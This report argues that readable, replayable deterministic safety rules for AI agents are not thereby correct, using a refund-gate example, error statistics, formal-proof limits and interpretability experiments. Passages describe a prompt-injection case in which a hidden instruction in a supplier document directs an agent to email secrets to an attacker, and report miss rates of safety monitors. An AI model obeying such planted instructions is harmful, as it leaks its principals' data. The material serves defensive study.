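# Why the auditability of deterministic safety rules does not make them correct

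## Deterministic rules, learned monitors and what it means for either to be correct

A software agent is a program that acts on other systems, for example by deleting files, sending mail or moving money. Most current agents run on a large language model. Nobody can predict every action such a model will propose, so developers often place a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate allows or blocks each proposed action.

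Developers build these gates in two main ways. A deterministic safety rule is an explicit condition, written by people or compiled by a program from a written policy, that always gives the same verdict on the same input. A learned monitor is a classifier or language model that assesses danger using patterns from its training data, and it has no explicit condition that a reader could use to work out the verdict. Makers of rule-based gates recommend them to auditors because an auditor can read the rule, rerun it on an old case and get the same answer. How well these checks support the claim that the rule prevents harm is a separate question.

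Suppose a shop lets an agent answer customers and issue refunds. The agent might issue a refund the shop doesn't owe, because the customer lied or the agent misread the order. The shop's engineers first build a gate as a rule that blocks every refund above $500. They model it on an example in *Why AI Agent Policies Must Be Deterministic, Not Probabilistic*, a post by PolicyLayer, which sells such gates. In that example, a charge of 60,000 cents fails a test that allows at most 50,000. The engineers then build a second version of the gate as a learned monitor, by training a classifier on several years of refunds that staff have marked as owed or not owed. The classifier takes the conversation and the amount for each new refund and returns a score between 0 and 1. The gate blocks the refund if the score is above 0.8.

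The rule passes a $480 refund for a parcel that nobody ordered and flags a $620 refund for a broken washing machine. The classifier may get both cases right, but no one can confirm that by reading its weights. From here on, a gate of either kind is correct if it flags dangerous cases and passes harmless ones in the conditions where it is used, as reliably as the setting requires. A shop can tolerate some bad refunds, but a hospital can tolerate far fewer wrong doses.

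### What auditors gain from a rule they can read and replay

A system is auditable if an outsider can read its logic, replay its decisions and trace each verdict to its cause. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) emphasises the need for records that let authorised parties reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. A deterministic rule can be auditable in several distinct ways.

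Reproducibility means that the same input gives the same output on every run. An auditor who replays yesterday's refund gets yesterday's verdict, so one test of an input covers every later occurrence of it. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing companies' financial controls, an auditor who has tested a fully automated control may rely on that test in later years without repeating it, provided that the control has not changed and the company still controls who can alter its programs. The standard also mentions a control designed for positive amounts that stops working once negative ones appear. The input includes any stored data that affects the verdict. PolicyLayer's model policy also caps a day's charges at $10,000, so replaying a charge requires the day's running total as well.

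Non-regression means that a new version still gives the right answer on every stored case that the old version got right. Engineers check it by rerunning old acceptance tests, which NASA's *Product Validation* calls regression testing. An example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, which presents the company's policy language, Cedar, shows why this is useful to an auditor. A policy grants bulk discounts except on limited-edition goods. Someone then narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy refused to discount, now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks as if it makes the policy stricter. A stored test with that order would have exposed the change.

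Inspection means finding faults by reading the rule or its code, without running it. Reading can cover cases that have never come up. For example, anyone who reads the shop's rule can see that it will not block any refund below $500. AWS argues that auditors without a technical background can understand its discount policy, but how many faults they would find has to be tested by experiment.

Traceability lets an auditor follow each verdict back to its cause. For a rule, the log can list the tool, the arguments, the condition and the result. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five questions that an auditor must answer from such records: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The paper proves that if the log omits a field that the policy refers to, such as the name of the person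 who approved a refund, nobody can decide compliance from the log, however many events it holds. Compliance here means compliance with a stated policy, so an auditor can prove that the $480 refund respected the $500 limit even though the shop lost $480 by paying it.

### Determinism, readability and authorship

A rule can be deterministic, readable or hand-written without being the other two. These properties are easy to treat as one because many rules have all three.

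A neural network with fixed weights is a long calculation, and any nondeterminism in its answers comes from how people run it. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next word or word fragment. The server converts these scores into probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of its logit, and usually picks the next word at random according to them. Engineers can remove this source of variation by fixing the random seed or always choosing the word with the top score. A subtler source is that computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of addition. Following work at Thinking Machines Lab, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces much of the variation that users see to this batching.

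Engineers can fix that too, though the server may run more slowly. vLLM, a widely used server, has a setting, still in beta, that makes its output independent of the batch, as its *Batch Invariance* page documents. For SGLang, a rival server, *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a loss of up to 52% of throughput in deterministic mode. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define deterministic inference exactly. With the weights, number formats and platform fixed, any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state must yield bit-for-bit identical logits, and identical words, at every output position that both runs reach. On one small model, Gemma3-4B, the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang failed this test in every kind of variation the team tried. On Llama3.1-8B, three of four configurations passed throughout. The team's own engine matched in all 5,488 comparisons across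 seven models. So the shop could run its classifier deterministically, replay a refund and get exactly the same 0.83, but it would understand no better why the classifier gave that score. Qin and colleagues note that their definition does not specify functional correctness, so a system can meet it and still produce the wrong outputs every time.

Rules can become hard to read while remaining deterministic. AWS gives an example of two Cedar policies that each look sensible alone. One permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and the other forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Because a prohibition overrides a permission in Cedar, no gold customer can get a refund. AWS warns that as the number of tools grows, managing policies without analysis software "becomes intractable". An auditor with several thousand lines of policies can read any single line and still not know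 what the whole set permits.

A language model can also write deterministic rules. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model extracted rules from a company's policy document, a program checked them, and a deterministic gate then enforced them. Before the checks, the model had turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past it. Anyone who reads the rule alongside the list of tools can see the fault, and the gate would have enforced the rule identically each time.

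Some systems mix these properties. In *VEPA* (2026), a language model converts the interaction into a structured event and fixed rules then judge that event, so the verdict is reproducible only for a given event. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes nearly the reverse arrangement in a gate for the company's coding agent. A fixed list of harmless tools lets routine actions through before they reach the model. The model judges commands against written criteria, which include more than twenty rules on what to block. Users can read all the criteria, but they cannot derive the verdict from them because the model decides how they apply.

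### Verification, validation and the counting of errors

A specification states precisely what a system must do. Engineers verify a system by testing it against its specification, and validate it by testing it against the need behind the specification. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes verification in terms of objective evidence "that specified requirements have been fulfilled", and validation in terms of requirements for "a specific intended use or application". For a safety rule, verification checks that the rule meets its specification, and validation checks that meeting it prevents the real harm. The shop's engineers verify their rule by confirming that it blocks a refund of $500.01 and passes one of $500.00. To validate it, they must find out whether bad refunds stop. NASA discusses products that pass verification and then fail validation, and recommends working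 out early, with the people who will use the product, how it will operate.

Validation needs counts. Suppose that the agent proposes 10,000 refunds in a year, that a later investigation finds 100 of them were not owed, and that the $500 rule had sorted them as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (not owed) | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless (owed) | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
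| Total | 367 | 9,633 | 10,000 |

The catch rate, also known as recall or sensitivity, is the share of dangerous cases that the gate flags (70 of 100, or 70%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (297 of 9,900, or 3%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous (70 of 367, or about 19%). The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous (here 1%).

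Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the gate. With catch rate c, false-alarm rate f and base rate b,

precision = cb / (cb + f(1 − b)).

If only 10 refunds in 10,000 were bad and the gate's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would catch 7 bad refunds and raise about 300 false alarms, so precision would drop to roughly 2%. Staff who review the flagged refunds would soon stop expecting to find bad ones. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when bad refunds are rare. The gate in the table is 96.7% accurate, but a gate that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on the same refunds.

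To fill in such a table, someone has to decide which cases were truly dangerous, and that decision can be wrong. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested a deterministic checker that halts a chain of agents when one hands faulty data to the next. The first version of the article reported gains in all six workflows, but three of the scoring programs had counted any early halt as a success. When Elina reviewed all 94 halts by hand, 35 were false alarms caused by defects in the checker, for a precision of about 63%.

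### Two inferences that fail

This report examines the inference that a deterministic rule is correct because we can read it and replay it. People who sell such rules make this inference today. PolicyLayer writes of its own product, "You know the policy is correct before deploying it," after describing a command that searches a policy file for missing counters, invalid operators, mismatched types and logical conflicts. The $500 rule has none of these faults, but it still lets the $480 refund through. A charitable reader could take "correct" to mean that the file is well formed and will do what is written in it, which is a modest and quite plausible claim about verification. But PolicyLayer also promises that a regulator who sees the policy and the logs will find "no gap between intent and implementation", which holds only if the shop intended a $500 limit. If the shop intended to stop refunds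 it does not owe, the rule does not implement that intent.

Other makers of deterministic gates reject the inference from determinism to correctness. *ToolGuardian* (2026) states that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and treats the rules as an executable version of a policy that may be incomplete. Elina makes the same distinction, noting that a badly configured rule can repeat the same wrong verdict indefinitely.

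A high test score does not settle whether a learned monitor is correct, because the score may still fall short of the degree of correctness required. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a trained guard achieved the best result of the guards compared, on tasks of the kind it had trained for. It cut the share of threat episodes in which a forbidden action went through from 14.77% to 8.22%, which still left about one attack in twelve successful.

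Scores also depend heavily on the test cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the monitor gating its coding agent blocked 89% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, while paid testers caught 13.6%. On synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, improvements cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns readers not to take the 7% as the rate on real traffic. An earlier version had missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval around the 17% is about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of those 52 actions or a later review had flagged it. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that everyone overlooked, so the true miss rate may be higher.

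## What reproducibility, regression tests, inspection and proof can establish

To conclude that the shop's $500 rule prevents bad refunds, an auditor has to establish four links between the rule on file and the loss it should prevent:

- Execution: the software runs the rule as written, on every action that the rule should cover.
- Translation: the rule matches the written policy.
- Purpose: following the policy prevents the harm.
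- Input: the data that the rule reads describe the world truly.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Execution fails if the agent can also issue refunds through an older tool that bypasses the gate. Translation fails if the policy allows $500 per order but the rule checks each payment separately, so two $300 payments for one order go through. The $480 refund for a parcel that nobody ordered complies with both the rule and the policy, so it is a failure of purpose. The input link fails if the refund tool sends the gate a number without a currency. The rule then treats £480 as $480 and allows a payment worth more than $500.

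Proving one part of a safety argument does not strengthen the other parts. In the invented year of 10,000 refunds, the rule caught 70 of the 100 bad ones. It would still catch 70 if the engineers proved that the gate runs the rule on every refund.

Some current products offer evidence only that a guardrail ran. *Runtime Guardrails Are Only as Good as They Are Effective* (Brown, 2026) describes Proof-of-Guardrail, a Sahara Labs AI system that uses secure hardware to prove cryptographically that a particular guardrail ran. Its makers acknowledge that a guardrail can still make errors and that attackers can get past it. Brown's firm sells independent testing, so it has an interest in distinguishing between having a guardrail and having one that works, but the makers of Proof-of-Guardrail make the same distinction.

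### Repeatable verdicts

Reproducibility is mainly evidence that a system ran the recorded rule. If an auditor reruns a thousand of a shop's logged refund decisions on the stored version of the rule and gets the same result every time, the shop probably did run that version. The rerun uses the same policy and the same recorded data, so it cannot expose a fault in either.

A deterministic rule also makes its errors systematic. Suppose that a gate's score for a case is the right score plus a fixed bias b plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging n independent runs reduces the noise to σ/√n but doesn't change b. A deterministic gate has no noise, so a thousand runs provide no more information than one about whether the verdict is right. Every customer with a broken $620 washing machine gets the same refusal, however many times they try. A gate with random errors might make just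 as many, but it would spread them over different customers.

Making a monitor random does not solve the problem. If it misses a given bad refund on 10% of attempts, independently each time, the probability that a fraudster gets the refund within k attempts is 1 − 0.9^k. This probability exceeds 50% by the seventh attempt and 90% by the 22nd. A deterministic rule that blocks the refund also blocks every identical retry, although the fraudster may learn to ask for a smaller refund.

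A systematic error is also easier to trace. An engineer can rerun the customer's case, get the same refusal, and change one field at a time until the verdict flips. With a noisy gate, the engineer would need many runs after each change to see whether it mattered.

Learned monitors can also be repeatable and wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges that pick the better of two answers. They gave each judge the same pairs several times to measure repeatability, and swapped the order of the answers to measure bias. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves, where 1 is perfect. Yet their share of verdicts for the first answer differed from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively. As Norman and colleagues point out, a judge that always picked the first answer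 would have a perfect repeatability score.

Combining several judges helps only with errors they do not share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes this point and gives an example of a shared bias, in which model judges' ratings of wordiness correlated with answer length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

Errors in a rule's inputs can be systematic too. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) built a labeller for training data that produces labels anyone can recompute. A language model first records attributes of a prompt, such as whether it asks for step-by-step instructions. Eight fixed rules then determine a verdict on the response from those attributes and some attributes of the response. Lyu and Rahmani reproduced all 465 training labels from the stored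 records.

They then compared the attributes the model assigned to 200 prompts with the most common view of six human raters. Leaving out ties and unusable outputs, the model matched the raters 78% of the time on whether a prompt had an educational framing, and 76% on whether it asked for steps. In all 43 errors about steps, the model recorded a request for instructions where the raters had found none. On a sensitive topic, that error makes the rules count a refusal as justified and a substantive answer as harmful. Lyu and Rahmani did not measure how often it changed a final label, but where it did, recomputing the label would give the same wrong label every time.

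### Pinned models and audit trails

The shop could get repeatable verdicts without a readable rule by pinning its classifier's weights, threshold and server settings. This has become practical for language models since 2025, when Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation in their output to batching. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the lab's argument against a rival explanation, that output varies because processor cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add up rounded numbers differently each time. The lab says a typical pass through a language model usually contains no such operation.

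An audit trail can also record decisions that nobody can replay exactly. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built one for a tool in which language models draft hazard analyses for engineers. Each run writes a manifest that lists the model, the random seed, the tool's version and hashes of the main input files. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the hash. The tool also logs the time of every model call and the hashes of the prompt and response, so an auditor can detect whether either was later altered.

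By default the tool keeps only the hashes, to limit how much data it holds. An auditor can use them to confirm that a transcript is genuine but not to recover a deleted one. A refund log of this kind would fail Nian and colleagues' test because it would omit the fields that the policy refers to.

Exact replay provides a check that a log alone cannot. In an exploratory run, Tetteh and colleagues saw one of their measures jump to full coverage of the safety principles they were testing. The jump disappeared when they repeated the experiment with randomness controlled, and they reported the failure to reproduce it.

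Neither a log nor a replay shows that the recorded inputs were true. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives the example of the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose false discrepancies led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. The Post Office logged Horizon's figures, audited them and acted on them, but the audit was based on the assumption that the figures were true.

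### Regression suites and the 3/n bound

A regression suite checks that cases the rules handled correctly before are still handled correctly. When a stored case comes from a real loss that someone investigated, the suite also supports the purpose link, but only for that case. A clean run over many cases can be evidence of a low failure rate, but only under the right conditions, in which case an upper bound on that rate is easy to derive.

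Let p be the unknown share of cases on which the gate gives the wrong verdict. If an auditor draws n cases independently and at random, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 cases without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 30,000, the bound falls to about 0.01%.

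Even a valid 1% bound on the error rate may be too weak when dangerous cases are rare. If 1% of refunds are bad, a gate that never blocks anything is wrong on 1% of refunds. It would still make no errors on 300 random refunds about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. To bound the share of bad refunds that the gate misses at 1%, the auditor needs to test it on 300 bad refunds and find no misses. At a base rate of 1%, finding that many means investigating about 30,000 refunds.

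The derivation also assumes that test cases are drawn at random from the cases the gate handles in use. Engineers instead add a case to a regression suite because it once went wrong or because someone thought of it, and they then adjust the rule until every case passes. The suite would therefore pass whatever the failure rate in use, so passing gives no bound on that rate, even when n is 30,000.

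A keyword classifier in Bajaj's own work sorts descriptions of AI failures into six classes by adding up weights for words and phrases. It agreed with Bajaj's labels on 49 of 50 incidents, but Bajaj had developed the patterns on those same incidents, 14 of which were synthetic composites, and had no others to test them on. Bajaj therefore presents the score as a sign of consistency and makes no claim about new incidents. If the 50 had been a random sample of new incidents, one error would have put the error rate below about 9% with 95% confidence. The classifier missed a case in which a financial agent made up a tool call, because the financial vocabulary tipped the score towards another class. Changing a weight might fix that error, but a perfect score on the same 50 incidents still wouldn't show how well the classifier would do on new ones.

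### Faults on the page

Inspection supports the translation link most directly, because a reader can compare the rule with the policy. A reader who knows the business can also question the purpose. One of Lyu and Rahmani's eight rules labels a response as harmful if the topic is sensitive, the prompt asks for a method or steps, and the response gives substantive information without refusing. The rule doesn't check whether the information is dangerous or a safe alternative. Any reader can see this omission in the text, and Lyu and Rahmani point it out themselves. But a reader can't tell from the rules that the model too often reports that a prompt asks for steps.

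Other faults are visible in the code but hard to notice. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short Python programs to control a simulated steel mill. A mill thins a hot slab by passing it between rollers several times, and the controller chooses how much thickness to remove on each pass. The best controller had a finishing step that removed all the remaining thickness if it was no more than the largest reduction allowed at that point.

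That condition looks obviously right, but the simulator allows reductions only in steps of 0.1 mm. In one run the slab had 3.400015 mm still to lose and the largest allowed pass was 3.4 mm, so the condition failed by 0.000015 mm. The controller then used another branch, which set a pass of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores passes below 1 mm, so the slab stayed as it was, and the deterministic controller repeated the same pass until the run ended. Experiments are needed to measure how often people notice faults like this in logic they can read.

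### Proof relative to a specification

That controller had also passed a formal proof. Siboni and colleagues used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to check each of 174 controllers. One property they checked was that a pass never makes the slab thinner than its target. To prove such a property, Z3 looks for an input that breaks it. If Z3 shows that none exists, the property holds for all valid inputs, including untested ones.

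Here the argument is short enough to follow by hand. Let t be the slab's current thickness, g the target thickness, L the mill's limit for one pass and r the reduction that the controller chooses. The simulator allows only reductions with

r ≤ min(L, 0.7t, t − g).

A violation would need r > t − g, but r is the minimum of three numbers, one of which is t − g, so r ≤ t − g and no violation is possible. The solver proved this property for all 174 controllers, and also proved that a pass never exceeds the mill's limit and never has a negative size.

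All three properties remained true while the best controller stalled, since a stalled controller never cuts too deep. It failed to finish 5 of 42 test cases outside the conditions used to develop the controllers, because none of the specifications required it to make progress. Siboni and colleagues give a one-line property that would have caught the fault. It requires the controller to remove at least 1 mm if at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm pass.

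The proofs also covered only targets between 5 and 15 mm, and the stalled run had a target of 2 mm. But the underlying flaw occurs inside the proved range too. With a 5 mm target, the controller chooses a 2.0 mm pass at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. The specifications also left out limits on the force and torque that a pass produces. Across 81 ordinary test cases, the best controller exceeded those limits 13 times, while a simple controller the team wrote by hand exceeded them 4 times.

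A proof also depends on the tool that produces it. When Siboni and colleagues ran their tool on all 174 controllers, they found that it had been proving false statements. One property required a larger reduction for a thicker slab. When the tool could not translate a line of Python, it sometimes kept the variable's old value, so it treated the reduction as constant and "proved" this property for 63 controllers. For another property, it compared a formula with itself and reported success for all 174. Once repaired, the tool proved the second property for 98 controllers and the first for none.

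Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, gave the general form of the argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). Smith opens with a false alarm in October 1960, when the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a large Soviet missile attack. Every program, Smith argues, relies on a model that includes some features of the world and omits the rest. The specification uses the terms of that model. A proof establishes that two descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. It does not establish how well the model fits the world, but the program acts on the world itself, including the features the model omits.

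James Fetzer, a philosopher of science, argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof could guarantee the behaviour of a running system, even in principle. Properties of a program as a mathematical object can be proved with certainty. But what a computer does when it runs the program also depends on the compiler, the chip and the power supply, which people can learn about only by observation.

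Ten computer scientists responded angrily to the article in a 1989 letter to the journal, saying that Fetzer had misunderstood the field and its aims. Specialists in verification already knew that a theorem about a program is not a theorem about a physical machine. The logician Jon Barwise took a middle position the same year, comparing verification to the rest of applied mathematics, where a proof concerns a model and people judge separately whether the model fits. Engineers at Computational Logic, a company in Texas, gave a practical reply by verifying a small system in layers, from a compiler down to the design of a microprocessor. This leaves testing to cover only the step from the chip's design to the physical chip.

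That reply works well against Fetzer, because engineers can write precise specifications for compilers and chips. It is much weaker against Smith, because verifying more layers beneath the $500 rule would make its execution more certain, but no lower layer defines which refunds the shop owes.

Recent work on agents states these limits openly. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a gate that enforces policies in Datalog, a logical language for databases. Their main example is an agent that reads a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction to email company secrets to an attacker. The rule against this is

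Deny(a) ← ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a).

The rule blocks any action a that sends something outside the company, has been influenced by untrusted material, and carries secret data. FORGE records which events depend on which. An event counts as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so the label follows the supplier's text through any number of steps to the email.

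FORGE guarantees that no action the policy denies will run, under two conditions. The gate must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect (the execution link), and the recorded facts must be faithful (the input link). The input condition is demanding because Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If nobody has marked the supplier's document as untrusted, the policy treats it as safe and the email goes out.

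Palumbo and colleagues say the guarantee is also only as good as the policy that users write. FORGE will let an unsafe action through if the policy allows it. A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but they do not formally guarantee the translation, because the model may drop a clause or misstate a condition. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the requirements. Those checks address the translation, but whoever wrote the policy remains responsible for its purpose.

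Their experiments measure outcomes that the formal guarantee does not cover. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in an agent's data, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs against an agent with a simple prompt-based defence. FORGE with a policy on the origin of data cut this to 0.9%. That figure includes some attempts that FORGE blocked. Excluding them, the rate was 0.2%, and those attacks worked through the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not intercept. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. The formal guarantee is compatible with any completion rate, and a company would want to know the rate before installing the gate.

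### Why general rules cover too much and too little

Better drafting can narrow the gap between a policy and its purpose, but some gap will probably remain. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that such doubts arise because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and may not have decided what they want in a case before it arises.

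This uncertainty remains when a rule is written as code. A deterministic rule will return a verdict on the toy car even though nobody decided the question, and the verdict will look as authoritative as any other. Rule authors can expose some of these gaps. Lyu and Rahmani's labeller, for example, abstains when no rule applies. They enumerated all 5,120 possible combinations of attributes and found 476 without a rule. But abstention helps only with gaps that the chosen attributes can express.

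Frederick Schauer, another philosopher of law, explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why even a clear rule goes wrong. A restaurant that bans dogs to prevent disturbance excludes a quiet guide dog but admits a noisy child. The rule uses "dog" as a proxy for "source of disturbance", and the two categories only partly overlap. Schauer calls a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. The $500 rule is both. Of the 10,000 invented refunds, it flagged 297 that the shop owed and passed 30 that the shop did not owe.

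Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A limit of $400 would stop the $480 refund, but also every genuine refund between $400 and $500. Extra conditions can reduce both errors, but each is another generalisation with its own exceptions. The rule "block every refund that we do not owe" would avoid both errors, but no program can run it until someone supplies a way to tell which refunds are owed.

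Schauer was not arguing against rules. People may reasonably accept some wrong results in exchange for predictable decisions and less discretion for the person deciding. The argument also doesn't favour learned monitors as such, because a score above 0.8 is another stand-in for "not owed", built from past refunds. A classifier can draw a finer boundary than a single dollar limit, but finding out whether that boundary fits better requires counting errors.

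*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap for agents as the set of all situation-action pairs on which the written policy and the required policy disagree. Its examples come from simulated customer service. An airline's written policy gives insured passengers a refund if they cancel for health or weather reasons, but the required policy also covers other unforeseen circumstances. A shop's policy lets customers exchange an item only for a different version, so a customer with a broken chair cannot get the same chair again. Another airline clause compensates passengers for a delay only if they also want to change or cancel their flight, although the delay alone should be enough. A gate that enforced these written policies exactly would refuse the customers in these examples every time, even though the required policies cover them.

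The examples show how easily a sensible-looking sentence can miss its purpose, but not how often this happens. Choi and colleagues built them from cases where a benchmark's answer key contradicted its written policy, and treated the key as the true requirement. Other users of the benchmark had treated such contradictions as mistakes in the key. In a real company, someone with authority would have to decide which was right, and neither a solver nor a replay could make that decision.

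Enforcing a rule can prevent the harm itself when the harm is a breach of a formal permission. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, agents in a medical research system needed a supervisor's approval before querying drug labels. Without FORGE they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs, and with it they made none. "Unauthorised" here means exactly what the rule checks, so enforcing the rule prevents the harm as defined. Most of the strongest cases for deterministic gates have this form, unlike deciding whether a customer is lying about a parcel.

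### From a known fault to a lasting repair

Auditability is most valuable after someone has discovered a fault, which often happens by other means. Of 36 public AI failures that Bajaj collected, 19 set off no alert and came to light through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The sample favours incidents serious enough to reach courts and newspapers, so the share may differ among other failures. A bad refund that complies with the rule will also set off no alert.

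Suppose the shop's accountants find the $480 refund. The engineers replay it and get the same verdict. The log shows that the refund passed because the amount was under $500, which rules out a bypassed gate and points to a flaw in the policy. They add a condition that blocks any refund without a matching order. They can tell from the text of the condition that it will change verdicts only on refunds without a matching order that the gate used to pass. If they retrained the classifier on the same case instead, they would have to rerun a large set of refunds to find out which other verdicts had changed.

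The engineers then store the $480 refund as a regression test, which will fail if a later change undoes the repair. Siboni and colleagues could do the same with the progress property missing from their catalogue. Their audit takes a median of 0.05 seconds per controller, so once they add the property, they can check it on every controller the language model writes. Because a deterministic rule makes the same error for everyone in the same circumstances, each such repair removes the error for all of them.

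## Experiments on whether people find errors in logic they can read

The condition that stalled the steel-mill controller was visible to anyone who read its logic. Inspection helps only if a reader notices such a fault, however, and since at least the 1970s researchers have measured how often people do. In most experiments, they give people a program or spreadsheet with known faults and count how many people find. A newer series of experiments tests whether people are better at correcting a formula's mistakes when they can see the formula.

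### A price formula, shown and hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated what flats on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model fitted to real sales. The simpler version of the model was

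price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Some participants saw these coefficients and others saw only the predicted price. A longer version of the model used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway, and again only some participants saw the coefficients. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one test flat, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

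In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each flat, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed its predictions best, which shows they understood it. Yet on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, since the model was more accurate on average than they were.

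The researchers then showed all participants an invented flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula ignores bedrooms and adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. The invented flat has no true price, but people who worked without any model valued it lower. Participants who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated figure than those who could not. On a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the simple formula overpriced by $541,000, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model.

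The paper reports these comparisons as t or F statistics. For two groups of similar size, they convert to Cohen's d, the gap between the group averages in standard deviations, by d ≈ 2t/√N, where N is the number of people compared. For the three-bathroom flat this gives:

| Experiment | Procedure | People compared | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Prices scaled down to US levels | 598 | 0.34 |
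| 3 | Own estimate before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 |
| 4 | No warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4 | Warning that the flat is unusual | 403 | 0.00 |

A positive d means that people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less. These effects are small to moderate. With no effect, a random person from the clear-model group would stay closer to the model than a random person from the black-box group 50% of the time. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, this rises to about 55% at a d of 0.19 and about 60% at 0.37.

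In the third experiment, participants priced all twelve flats before they had heard of any model. They then saw each prediction beside their own first estimate, which they could revise, and the gap disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that people who have already studied a flat are more likely to have noticed its three bathrooms. The second is that in the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their final price. Those who understood the formula had guessed a high number, which may have raised their own estimate.

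The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step to separate these explanations. The gap appeared again, so the guess on the screen cannot be the whole cause. Half the participants were also told, in red text, that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, the gap disappeared for the three-bathroom flat. For an even more unusual flat, with the same rooms in 350 square feet, it shrank from about 0.35 to 0.16 and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the coefficients probably overloaded people with information, so that they failed to notice the flat was unusual.

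Someone has to know that a case is unusual before they can write such a warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to detect outliers, but people would then be relying on a learned model to help them supervise a readable one. The third experiment suggests a simpler measure, in which a reviewer at the shop could decide whether a $480 refund is owed before seeing the $500 rule's decision.

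The participants were members of the public who were paid between $1 and $2.50 to price flats, not to look for faults in a formula. People can also adjust a price by degrees, whereas a safety rule either allows or blocks an action. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about a trained auditor who spends an afternoon studying the rule, though they are better evidence about a clerk who reviews refunds all day with the rule on the screen.

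The researchers themselves saw from the coefficients that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the three-bathroom flat to exploit this. They note that a black box would have made such analysis harder.

### Reading code and spreadsheets for faults

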